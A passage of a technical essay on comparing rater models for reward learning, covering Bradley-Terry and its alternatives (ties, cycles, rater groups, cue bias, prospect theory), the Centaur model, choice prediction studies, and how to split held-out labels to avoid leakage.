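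The standard theory is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. It was only 24% complete, where 100% means predicting as well as a neural network trained on the same games, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those for BEAST-GB. A behavioural model that allowed for risk aversion, limited reasoning about the opponent and inconsistent choices was 82% complete. Like stochastic prospect theory, it uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a multiplier, here called η, for how consistently people choose the better option. It compares the options' expected utilities, given what the player thinks the opponent will do. If these differ by 1, an η of 2 means that 88% of people choose the better option, and an η of 0.5 means that 62% do.

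Researchers usually fit one η for all games. Zhu and colleagues let a neural network set it separately for each game, together with the player's depth of reasoning and their beliefs about how consistent the opponent is. Completeness rose to 97%, and was still 96% when they fixed only the depth of reasoning, at two steps. The player's own consistency mattered more than their beliefs about the opponent's.

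The researchers then looked for the features that made people less consistent. Games were harder when the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning to find or when the options involved awkward trade-offs, and the size and spread of the payoffs also mattered. They combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with new participants. In games with higher index scores, people took longer and were less sure of their choices, but both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

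Comparing two long technical answers is presumably harder than comparing a polite reply with a rude one. A rater model with the same η for both comparisons would imply that two technical answers with a 60–40 split are almost equally good, when one may be much better in a way that raters struggle to see.

### Why large comparisons disagree

The most extensive comparison of published theories ranked them differently than the competitions did. *The Wisdom of Model Crowds* (He, Analytis and Bhatia, 2021) tested 58 models on 76,910 choices by 825 people from 19 existing data sets. It fitted and tested each model separately on each person's choices, using 10-fold cross-validation.

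Two versions of cumulative prospect theory made the fewest wrong predictions on gambles that mixed gains and losses. A "dual-systems" model, in which emotion and deliberation jointly determine the choice, made the fewest on gambles with gains only. A version of cumulative prospect theory had the lowest squared error on both kinds of gamble. BEAST had comfortably beaten prospect theory in the 2015 competition.

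Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, set out to explain the conflict. Plonsky is one of BEAST's developers, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he and Agassi reused the original data and methods. They found errors in four of the 19 data sets and dropped all four. In three, the labels identifying the problems did not match the original experiment. In the fourth, people had faced many problems twice, so the same problem could appear in both the training and the test data.

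The simplest reason for the conflict is that the comparison by He and colleagues didn't include BEAST. They left out models that have to simulate choices to make a prediction, because such models are slow and awkward to fit. Agassi and Plonsky added BEAST, refitted to each person, and AdaBEAST, a more flexible version that drops the fixed weight on expected value and lets people use each type of mental sampling at a different rate. Under the original procedure, AdaBEAST came fifth on mixed gambles and tenth on gains, and prospect theory still came first. BEAST did reasonably well on mixed gambles but badly on gains.

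The choice of problems explained more. BEAST's poor results on gains came largely from experiments whose designers had picked gambles to show that the set of problems a person faces can shift their choices, whereas the competitions mostly drew problems at random from a large space. Only two of the 15 remaining data sets consisted entirely of randomly drawn problems, and AdaBEAST beat all 58 published models on both.

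The studies also differed in whom they predicted. He and colleagues predicted further choices by the same people whose earlier choices they had used to fit the models, whereas entrants in the competitions had to predict the average choices of new people. Agassi and Plonsky therefore repeated the analysis for people whose data had not been used to fit the models. They predicted each person's choices by averaging a model's predictions for everyone else in the experiment. BEAST and AdaBEAST both moved into the top three on mixed gambles. On gains, there was no statistically significant difference between AdaBEAST and the leading model, which was now a third theory, based on how much a payoff stands out. Prospect theory is flexible enough to capture one person's habits in one experiment, but this flexibility helps less in predicting new people. Agassi and Plonsky acknowledge that averaging may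 also favour models whose predictions hardly vary from person to person.

Someone choosing a rater model can use whichever of these tests is closer to their own situation. A general chatbot serves millions of people who never labelled anything, and its prompts come from ordinary use, so the test on new people and randomly drawn problems is more relevant. The original test by He and colleagues is a better guide for an assistant that adapts to a single user.

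A team may not have to choose a single model. He and colleagues found that no one model was best for everybody, and that several weighted combinations of the 58 models, including a plain average of the five that had done best on the training data, predicted better than any single model. *The collective wisdom of behavioral game theory* (Huang and Golman, 2024) found the same for strategic games, where the best weighted average of seven models predicted new choices significantly better than any of the seven.

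### Centaur, a language model trained on experiments

All these models work on one kind of task, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to build one model for any psychological experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 experiments into text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and trained the open language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each response. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the model's size. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

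The researchers tested Centaur on four increasingly unfamiliar kinds of data. They measured log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what people did, so a lower score means better predictions.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
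| A familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A log loss of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the actual response a probability of about 64%, and a log loss of 0.56 means about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the familiar experiments that had such a model.

The tests on changed tasks are harder to interpret. In the third, the specialised model did little better than guessing evenly among three options, which would score 1.10, so it was easy to beat. Llama is the more informative comparison there, and Centaur clearly beat it too. Centaur also clearly beat Llama in logical reasoning, but its score was poor. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers. If every response was a choice among five, guessing evenly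 would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

Centaur's good predictions do not show that it uses the task instructions. In the main tests, it is given a person's earlier responses before it predicts the next one. People often repeat themselves or return to an option that has just earned a reward, so a model could score well just by continuing such patterns. The test with a new story doesn't rule this out, because it replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets but kept the same underlying task, so any patterns in the responses would also stay the same.

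Binz and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which Centaur received its own earlier responses instead of a person's. In a task with two uncertain options, it earned about as much as people did and explored the less familiar option to a similar extent. In another task, its simulated participants varied in their strategies much as real ones do. In a third, it correctly predicted another player's moves 64% of the time when the player was human but only 35% when it was an artificial agent. People in the original experiment were also worse at predicting the artificial agent. This is decent evidence that Centaur reproduces human behaviour and doesn't merely extend a sequence, but it covers only three kinds of experiment out of 160, all closely related to its training data.

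A more direct check would be to rewrite the instructions so that a sensible person would respond differently, for example by asking for the worse option. If the predictions stayed the same, the model would not be using the instructions. Teams can run this check on their own rater models whenever they change their labelling guidelines, because a model trained under the old guidelines may keep predicting the old labels.

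Centaur gives the probability of each response but does not separately estimate what the person values, so a developer who uses it as a rater model cannot get a reward function directly from it.

### Two thousand labels and two million

A team with 2,000 labels has about as much data as the smallest training set in the choices13k experiment, where starting from BEAST more than halved the error. It makes sense for such a team to fix almost all of the rater model in advance and fit only one or two parameters, such as the rate of random answers. BEAST can't be used as the rater model because it needs payoffs and probabilities, which chatbot answers don't have. But training first on simulated choices can be done with any model that can generate labels. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tried this with language models, training them on 20,000 choices labelled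 by BEAST and then on human choices between gambles described in words.

A team with 2,000 labels can also easily average a few plausible rater models. It will have trouble telling which of its candidate models predicts best, because it may hold out only a few hundred labels. In the choices13k research, BEAST's error varied widely from one random sample of 210 problems to the next, so a small difference between two rater models on a few hundred labels is quite likely to be luck.

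With 2 million labels, a team has about eight times as many judgments as choices13k contains, so it can learn much more of the model from the data. The studies of gambles and games suggest starting with a model in which raters' consistency can vary with the difficulty of the comparison and the value of an answer can depend on the alternative. Theory-based features are still worth including, since they improved BEAST-GB's predictions even on the full data set.

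An unrestricted network is also worth training at this scale, even if the team never uses it as the rater model. If it predicts held-out labels no better than a simple model, the team has little reason to make the simple model more complex. If it does better, the comparisons where the two models disagree most show what the simple model is missing. Ho and Griffiths describe researchers using this method on more than 10 million judgments about which pedestrians a driverless car should hit in an unavoidable crash. The researchers kept improving an interpretable model until it predicted about as well as the network.

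Neither label count is a fixed threshold. About a dozen numbers describe a pair of gambles in the competitions, but a pair of chatbot answers is far more complicated, so even 2 million labels may be too few for a very flexible rater model. A team can check whether it has enough by fitting each candidate to 1%, 10% and 100% of its training labels and plotting the error on the same held-out set. If the theory-based model has levelled off while the flexible one is still improving, more labels will probably favour the flexible one. If the flexible model is already ahead, the theory's assumptions are reducing accuracy and the team can start relaxing them.

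## Choosing the rater models to compare

A comparison can only find the best of the models it includes, so a reward-learning team should start with models based on different assumptions about raters. The table lists ten. Δ is the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B), and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), so the Bradley-Terry model is σ(Δ).

| Rater model | Probability that a rater prefers A to B | Labels that would count against it |
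|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | σ(Δ) | The log-odds for A over B and for B over C don't add up to those for A over C |
| Thurstone | Φ(Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve | Upsets between very unequal answers are common |
| Luce-Shepard with random answers | ε/2 + (1 − ε)σ(βΔ) | Raters are much less consistent on some comparisons than on others with the same Δ |
| Trade-off noise | σ(Δ/d), where d is how much A and B differ | Raters are as consistent on awkward trade-offs as on simple comparisons |
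| Rao-Kupper (allows ties) | σ(Δ − η) | Ties are as common between unequal answers as between equal ones |
| Rater reliability | σ(θΔ), with a separate θ for each rater | Raters who are consistent with themselves disagree with one another |
| Groups of raters | The average of σ(Δ) over the groups, weighted by size, with separate rewards for each group | A rater's label on one pair doesn't help to predict the same rater's label on another |
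| Rewards plus cycles | σ(Δ + c), where c depends on the pair | Cycles are no more common than chance would produce |
| Cue bias | σ(Δ + bx), where x is a cue such as which answer came first | Changing the cue makes no difference |
| Prospect theory | σ(v(r(A) − z) − v(r(B) − z)), where v is steeper for losses | Choices stay the same when the reference point z moves |

Held-out labels can't distinguish all ten models, because a network that can learn any rewards can offset some of the differences between them. For example, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the Luce-Shepard predictions unchanged. So β matters only if the team knows the rewards or lets β vary between raters or comparisons.

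### Random error

The Thurstone model, which assumes normally distributed errors, makes almost the same predictions as the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that 84.5% prefer A to C, and the Thurstone model predicts 85.3%. Even with 8,000 labels on that pair, the difference would be only about twice the sampling error, so the plain Thurstone model is hardly worth including in the comparison.

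A fuller version lets the errors be correlated. Two answers that differ by one sentence share most of their strengths and flaws, so a rater who overrates one will probably overrate the other, and the small difference between them is easier to see. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, using 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They gave a score to each of 129 chatbots rather than to each answer. Adding correlated errors to the Bradley-Terry model cut the typical error in the predicted number of wins from 29.7 to 17.4 on the data used for fitting. On held-out data, the error fell only from 27.4 to 27.1, and a second measure got slightly worse.

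Under the Luce-Shepard rule, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^βr, so for two options it is the Bradley-Terry model with a consistency parameter. With three or more options, the rule also predicts that the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B stays the same whatever else is on offer. If A and B each attract half the raters, the rule predicts that adding a near-copy of A will leave each option with a third. More plausibly, raters would split A's half between A and its copy. A team that collects rankings can check this prediction with the Plackett-Luce model, in which a rater picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that popular ranking models often give probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies.

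Christiano and colleagues set ε, the share of comparisons that raters judge at random, at 10%. Teams can estimate ε from comparisons in which one answer is obviously better. If raters get nearly all of these right, ε should be close to zero.

The trade-off model comes from economics. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a phone plan that costs $10.95 a month and $4.45 per gigabyte. Buyers can easily see that a plan at $11 and $3.45 is better for almost anyone. A plan at $32 and $1.60 may also be better, but the buyer has to weigh a higher fixed fee against cheaper data. In the paper's experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated problem when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest. The model had a completeness of 70% for goods with several features and over 90% for gambles and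 delayed payments. These choices had explicit numbers, so a team applying the model to chatbot answers would first need a measure of d, perhaps from separate ratings of accuracy, clarity and tone.

### Ties

Many interfaces let raters say that two answers are equally good, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow. In the Rao-Kupper model, raters declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold, η. With η at 0.5, they would declare a tie in 24% of comparisons when the answers are equally good and in 11% when the rewards differ by 2. The Davidson model uses another formula but also predicts that ties become rarer as the difference grows.

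Votes on chatbots don't fit this pattern well. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, of which 30–40% were ties. Ties were about as common between chatbots with very different ratings as between those with similar ratings. They were 37% more likely than usual on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest, and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The researchers also used four rating systems to predict each vote from the earlier ones. Predictions improved by 0.5–3% on average when the systems ignored ties while updating the ratings, even though the votes being predicted still included ties.

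This counts against tie models that give each chatbot a single score, but less clearly against models that score each answer. A strong chatbot and a weak one can both correctly name the capital of France, and a model that gave those two answers equal rewards would rightly predict a tie.

Ameli and colleagues tried to fix the problem by letting the threshold depend on which chatbots were being compared. With ten extra parameters per chatbot, the Rao-Kupper model's overall error on held-out data fell from 52.8 to 32.7. With twenty, the model fitted the training data better than with ten, but its held-out error rose to 53.0, slightly above where it had started.

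### Raters who differ

The reliability model assumes that all raters want the same things and differ only in how consistently they choose them. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted it to 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes by 42 people. Squared error in their prediction test fell from 0.1234 to 0.1208, a gain slightly smaller than the margin they give for each figure. They recommend warning or excluding raters with a negative θ, which means that the rater tends to prefer answers others reject. Such a rater may be careless, but may also belong to a minority with different values, a possibility the model can't represent.

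Repeated labels help to separate differences in taste from inconsistent answers. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, seven people compared videos. Two raters agreed on 66.9% of comparisons on average, but one rater who did all 750 comparisons twice gave the same answer 89.7% of the time. If everyone had shared that person's tastes and reliability, the two figures would be about the same. The gap suggests that tastes differed, but the other six may have been less careful, and the repeat rater may have remembered some earlier answers. Asking every rater to repeat a few dozen comparisons would be a better test.

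A group model gives each group its own rewards. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted one to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should sacrifice. The largest component (59% of comparisons) protected children and pregnant women, the second (26%) favoured doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and a third accounted for the rest. They tested held-out prediction only on choices made by language models, where a mixture usually predicted as well as or better than a single set of rewards.

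A mixture can predict well even if its components are not groups with different values. Chawla and colleagues asked language models which of two cities was larger. In the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, Denver ranked third in two components and 41st in the main one. A team that finds two groups among its human raters should check whether they disagree about values or are confused about particular facts.

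According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a team cannot identify hidden groups of raters from pairwise labels alone and needs rankings of at least three answers. One person's labels on all three pairs among answers A, B and C give much the same information, provided the team records who gave them.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the Bradley-Terry model with four models that adapt to the user. On lifestyle questions, two of the four predicted the preferred answer about 67% of the time, compared with 58% for Bradley-Terry, but on art questions neither beat it. A language model wrote each pair of answers, one to satisfy the user's stated criteria and one to violate them. Human annotators checked the result, but the users themselves did not choose between the answers.

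### Cycles

A cycle occurs when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards can produce this, except through random error. People may have cyclic preferences if they attend to different features in different comparisons.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces the General Preference Model, which represents each answer as a vector instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the answers are points on a circle, and each beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three evenly spaced points then behave like rock, paper and scissors. But no fourth point can beat all three, so this version can't represent an answer that is better than everything in a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding an ordinary reward, which gives the σ(Δ + c) in the table.

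Huang and colleagues trained the hybrid on public preference data and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model picks a correct answer from several. The hybrid scored 57.6% against 55.9% for Bradley-Terry when both were built on a small language model, and 71.0% against 70.1% when both were built on a larger one. They emphasise its results on questions with several correct answers, but the published percentages imply about 102 such questions, so the gain with the larger model was a single question. They also trained policies with the hybrid, and GPT models judged the results favourably. Neither test measures how well the hybrid predicts new human votes.

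A team looking for cycles in its own labels needs at least three answers to the same question, as *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) points out. It also needs to know how many cycles to expect by chance. If raters flipped coins, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic. Even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, and 60% of raters preferred A to B and 60% preferred B to C, collecting one label per pair would produce a cycle 22% of the time. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' taste in films, compares the observed number of cycles with both coin flips and labels simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model.

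*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applied a similar simulation to 57,477 human votes on 64 chatbots and describes the results as consistent with its theory that uneven attention causes cycles. But the votes came from many people asking different questions, and pooling them can create cycles even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Such cases may be fairly unusual. In a simulation for *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), about 6% of randomly generated mixtures of the six possible rankings produced a cycle.

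### Three predictions for the same pair

Suppose A is a two-sentence answer, B is a paragraph and C is a full page, and all three are correct. In the training labels, 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Nobody has yet compared A with C.

The Bradley-Terry model treats each 60% as a reward difference of 0.405. The two differences add up to 0.81, so the model predicts that 69% will prefer A to C.

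In a two-group model, 60% of raters might always prefer the shorter answer and 40% the longer one. The model then predicts that 60% of raters will prefer A to C, no matter how much shorter A is.

In a purely cyclic model, the three rewards are equal and c is 0.405 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. The model then predicts that only 40% of raters will prefer A to C. Raters might behave this way if they like brevity when the lengths are similar, but notice missing content when one answer is far shorter.

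| Model | Prefer A to C | Prefer both A to B and B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 69% | 36% |
| Two groups | 60% | 60% |
| Cyclic | 40% | 36% |

About 200 labels comparing A with C would easily distinguish the cyclic model from the other two, and probably those two from each other. The last column shows why rater identities are useful. In the two-group model, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, whereas in the other two, a rater's labels are independent.

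If 60% turn out to prefer A to C, the Bradley-Terry prediction has a log loss of 0.692 on that pair. Predicting 50% would score 0.693, so the Bradley-Terry model does only slightly better, even though it predicts the favourite correctly, because its probability for A is too high.

With only three answers, the hybrid of rewards and cycles has enough parameters to fit every pair exactly, so it can match any result for A against C. It predicts a particular result only if the team restricts it, as the equal rewards do here, or trains it on many similar answers.

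### Length, order and reference points

Raters may respond to cues that have nothing to do with quality. The order of the answers is the easiest of these cues to test, because a team can show the same pair in both orders. If 55% of raters choose whichever answer comes first, the order term b is 0.2 in log-odds. A reward model that reads one answer at a time can't learn this effect, so a rater model with an order term can predict better than one without.

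Length bias is harder to test for, because length is a property of the answer itself. A reward network can learn to give longer answers higher rewards, and its predictions will then match those of a model with a separate length term. Held-out labels therefore can't show whether raters value length or are biased towards it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists length bias among the weaknesses of Bradley-Terry reward models, but also suggests that longer answers are more likely to contain what the rater wanted, which would be a good reason to prefer them. A team could test for bias by padding some answers without adding information. Other evidence comes from trained policies. Huang and colleagues noticed that training with the General Preference Model tended to produce longer answers, and they used a benchmark that corrects for length.

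Prospect theory also reduces to the Bradley-Terry model if the reference point that separates gains from losses is fixed, because a network can learn the adjusted values as its rewards. The theory makes a distinct prediction only when the reference point moves. To test for this, a team could show some raters an excellent answer first and others a poor one, then check whether the two groups judge the next pair differently.

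The best-known use of prospect theory in this field is KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), introduced in 2024. It learns from single outputs that people have marked as good or bad. An output's reward, r, depends on how much more likely the policy is to produce it than before training. Training aims to increase σ(β(r − z)) for good outputs and σ(β(z − r)) for bad ones, where z is a reference point based on how far the policy has moved overall. Separate weights let bad outputs count for more or less than good ones.

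This objective gives no probability that a rater prefers A to B, and KTO's developers mainly judged it by the policies it produced. A good policy would not show that raters are averse to losses, since KTO could work well for other reasons. A team could test the idea by treating σ(β(r − z)) as the probability that a rater marks an output as good, and scoring those predictions on held-out marks.

### Is the Bradley-Terry model good enough?

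The clearest recent evidence against the Bradley-Terry model comes from language models used as judges. Chawla and colleagues gave seven of them repeated choices in four tasks and applied a test adapted from Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024). If each option has one value and the errors are independent, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as it beats B and at least as often as B beats C. All seven models' choices broke this rule more often than random error would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options constant.

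That result doesn't show that a judge needs several sets of values. The trade-off model gives each answer a single reward and can break the same rule, because A and C may be harder to compare with each other than with B. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate correlated errors from a mixture. It is also uncertain how far findings about language models apply to human raters.

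Defenders of the Bradley-Terry model mostly argue that it is a useful approximation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often cyclic and depend on context, but uses the model as a "smooth surrogate" for them. It corrects labels that conflict with a trusted reward model, or gives them less weight. This may well produce a better reward model, but it removes some of the labels that would count against Bradley-Terry, so a fair comparison of rater models needs the raw labels.

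*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the approximation precisely. Even if the model is wrong, there is one set of scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds. In the two-group example above, where every split is 60–40, those scores predict 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 63% for A over C, all within about three percentage points of the truth. In the cyclic example, the best scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and misses the cycle.

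Even if the approximation predicts well, its scores can be misleading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that when raters disagree, the fitted scores depend on which raters took part and how the team combined their labels, so they are not a neutral measure of human preference.

The evidence so far is good reason to keep the Bradley-Terry model as a candidate for human labels. On Chatbot Arena votes, adding correlated errors hardly improved held-out predictions, and modelling individual reliability helped only a little. Group models seem the most promising alternatives where people disagree about values, but they have not yet been properly tested on held-out human votes.

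### Four baselines

Every comparison should include a constant prediction of 50%, which has a log loss of 0.693. A model with a higher log loss gives more misleading probabilities than this baseline, even if it usually picks the right favourite.

The second baseline predicts from a simple cue, such as which answer is longer. The team estimates the probability by counting how often the longer answer wins in the training labels. If it wins 60% of the time, the baseline gives every longer answer a 60% chance of winning and has a log loss of about 0.673 on similar data. A reward model with 65% accuracy would then be only five percentage points more accurate than this baseline. If the team suspects that raters also respond to other cues, such as bullet points or a confident tone, it can combine them with length in a small logistic regression.

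The third is whatever model the team uses now, which may not be the textbook version. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, uses a scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which gives more weight to comparisons in which the rater expressed a stronger preference. It cites earlier results in which this loss worked better than the ordinary one. The current model should get the same network, labels and tuning effort as the other models. Otherwise a new rater model may look better because someone spent longer tuning it.

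The last baseline is a flexible learner, such as an unrestricted network that takes both answers as input together. It shows how much room the simpler models have to improve. Such a network is awkward to use for training a policy because it has to compare answers in pairs. Ranking 100 answers takes 4,950 comparisons, while an ordinary reward model computes only 100 scores. The extra computation matters much less in a one-off test. The flexible learner should also receive any extra information the other candidates use, such as the rater's identity or the order of the answers. Otherwise, a simple model could beat it just because the simple model was given more information.

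## Deciding which ratings to hold out

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) follows common practice and measures a reward model's generalisation by its accuracy on preference data unseen in training. But an unseen label may come from a new rater, concern a new prompt, or be a third opinion on a pair that two other raters judged in the training data. The choice of held-out labels therefore determines which claim the score supports. The table lists the main options, roughly from easiest to hardest.

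| Held-out data | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| New labels on old pairs | The model predicts how more raters would split on the same comparisons |
| New pairs | It predicts other comparisons between answers to familiar prompts |
| New prompts or tasks | It can judge answers to questions that were not in the training data |
| New raters | Its predictions hold for people who labelled none of the training data |
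| Outputs from a newer policy | It still ranks answers correctly after the policy has changed |
| A new rating interface | Its predictions don't depend on how the team asked the question |

### How labels leak

The simplest split holds out a random 20% of the labels. Suppose three raters judged each pair. For any held-out label, the chance that both other labels on the same pair were also held out is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. So 96% of held-out labels are for pairs that also appear in training.

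This can make a useless model look good. Imagine a lookup table that stores the training labels for each pair, predicts the more common one, and guesses if there is a tie or no label. It uses nothing about the content of the answers. If 80% of raters prefer the better answer in every pair, the table predicts about 67% of the held-out labels correctly. A perfect model would get 80%. On new pairs, the perfect model would still get 80%, but the table would get 50%. A large reward model can memorise pairs in much the same way. (Lookup tables do have a proper use. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, recommends them for estimating the best achievable score when each item has many observations.)

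Keeping all the labels on a pair together fixes this problem, but the answers in a held-out pair can still appear in training as parts of other pairs. If raters rank four answers to a prompt, giving six pairs, and the pairs are split 80/20 at random, this happens to both answers in a held-out pair 92% of the time. Such a split is a good test of a rater model, because if training labels compare A with B and B with C, held-out labels on A and C show whether the model combines the rewards correctly. It is a poor test of a reward model, which may have memorised a score for each answer, so a team testing a reward model should hold out whole prompts.

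A held-out prompt may be a reworded version of a training prompt. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for cheating by AI agents, describes near-duplicates as a form of leakage that searches for matching text don't catch. Leakage also occurs when samples from a common source end up on both sides of the split. Teams can reduce both kinds by keeping similar prompts, and prompts from the same conversation, on the same side.

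### The generalization criterion

Cross-validation repeatedly splits data from a single design, so the training and test comparisons are of the same kind. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, point out that cross-validation therefore adds little when samples are large. Two large random samples from the same design are almost identical, so the model that fits the first best, usually the most complex one, will almost certainly predict the second best too. Their argument applies well to rater models with few parameters, but less well to reward models, which can overfit even large sets of labels.

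Their alternative, the generalization criterion, tests models on new conditions:

1. Divide the conditions into a calibration set, which must be rich enough to estimate every parameter, and a generalization set, on which the models should disagree.
2. Fit each model to the calibration set.
3. Check that the parameter estimates are precise, and return to step 1 if they aren't.
4. Use the fitted parameters to predict the generalization set, and return to step 1 if the models' predictions are too similar.
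5. Compare the predictions with what people did.
6. Choose the model with the smallest error.

Busemeyer and Wang demonstrated the method on simulated choices between two risky actions. The choices came from a model fitted to real students' behaviour, in which people choose less consistently when the difference in payoff is more variable. They fitted three other models, each either simpler or built differently, to 17 problems with small and medium payoffs, and tested them on 12 problems with large payoffs. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

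| Model | Small and medium payoffs (AIC) | Large payoffs (G²) |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, constant noise | 841 | 6,420 |
| Six parameters, constant noise | 45 | 74,216 |
| Two parameters, variable noise | 177 | 272 |

The AIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The six-parameter model still had the best AIC score, though it was by far the worst on large payoffs. The two-parameter model predicted the new problems best, even though it was wrong about how people value money. It was right about the noise. Because the researchers built variable noise into the data, the result shows that the method can find a correct principle, but it doesn't show that real people follow that principle.

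A team could apply the criterion by fitting rater models to comparisons of short answers and testing them on long ones. Step 4 is especially useful because labels are expensive and two models often agree. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automates something similar. Its method searches a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the answers on which two reward models disagree most. Labelling these cases can show which model is better where they differ, but not how accurate either is on ordinary prompts.

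The criterion assumes that a model's parameters stay the same in the new conditions. If they obviously won't, Busemeyer and Wang allow a weaker version in which every candidate model re-estimates the same number of parameters. For example, a team that adds a "tie" button could refit one tie threshold per model and keep all other parameters fixed.

The choice prediction competitions that Erev and colleagues reported in 2010 used this method, but the organisers drew the test problems by the same random procedure as the estimation problems, so the test was easier than one that moves from small payoffs to large ones. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (2008) made a bigger change by fitting eight learning models to each person's choices in one gambling task and using them to predict the same person's choices in another.

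### New prompts and new raters

The best evidence on how well models fitted to one group of people predict another comes from economics. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory with two flexible machine-learning methods, one of them a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The data cover 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Participants had stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a given gamble.

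They first used cross-validation within each group. Both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, although prospect theory's average error was only 6% higher than the random forest's. They then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. To make the results comparable, they divided each error by the lowest error any candidate achieved when fitted to the second group itself, so a score near 1 is about as good as possible. The forest often transferred well, but when it did badly, its errors were much larger than prospect theory's. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest and from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory.

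The change of gambles, rather than the change of people, seems to have caused these failures. One of the papers had used almost the same gambles in 30 countries. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis on those 30 countries, the theories and the flexible methods had nearly identical transfer errors.

They explain the difference with an example. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this value perfectly. The next gamble pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The fitted theory predicts just under $11 because it includes a rule for how value depends on prizes and probabilities. The tree was fitted to only one gamble, so it predicts $3 again.

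The random forest did particularly badly when its training gambles covered a narrow range. In three groups, every gamble had the same two prizes. After training on one of those groups, the forest's error was typically about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times after training on any other group. The flexible methods also transferred worse when tuned by cross-validation within the training group than when left at their default settings. A team that expects its prompts to change should therefore hold out whole kinds of prompts, and split the data the same way when tuning its models.

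More varied training data helps models transfer. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap between theories and flexible methods. BEAST-GB, the hybrid of theory and decision trees, also transferred well after training on 14 experiments.

Reward models show smaller losses in the few tests available. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts into other languages. Rankings can also change between topics. Ma and colleagues tested how well three sizes of the Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama models predict individual users' preferences. The largest was the most accurate on questions about art and about society, but the least accurate on lifestyle, where it scored 67.0% and the smallest scored 70.8%. The test had 989 lifestyle pairs, few enough that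 this reversal could be due to chance. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow requests for different styles, three Skywork models kept the same order in chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

How to split the raters depends on whom the system will serve. *PEBS* (2026) notes that pooling everyone's labels fits an average rater who may not match any actual person. That may be acceptable for a general chatbot, and holding out every label from some raters directly tests how well the pooled model predicts new people. InstructGPT's reward model did only slightly worse on unfamiliar raters, but those raters were contractors for the same firm as the ones it was trained on, so the result doesn't show how well the model would predict the public's preferences.

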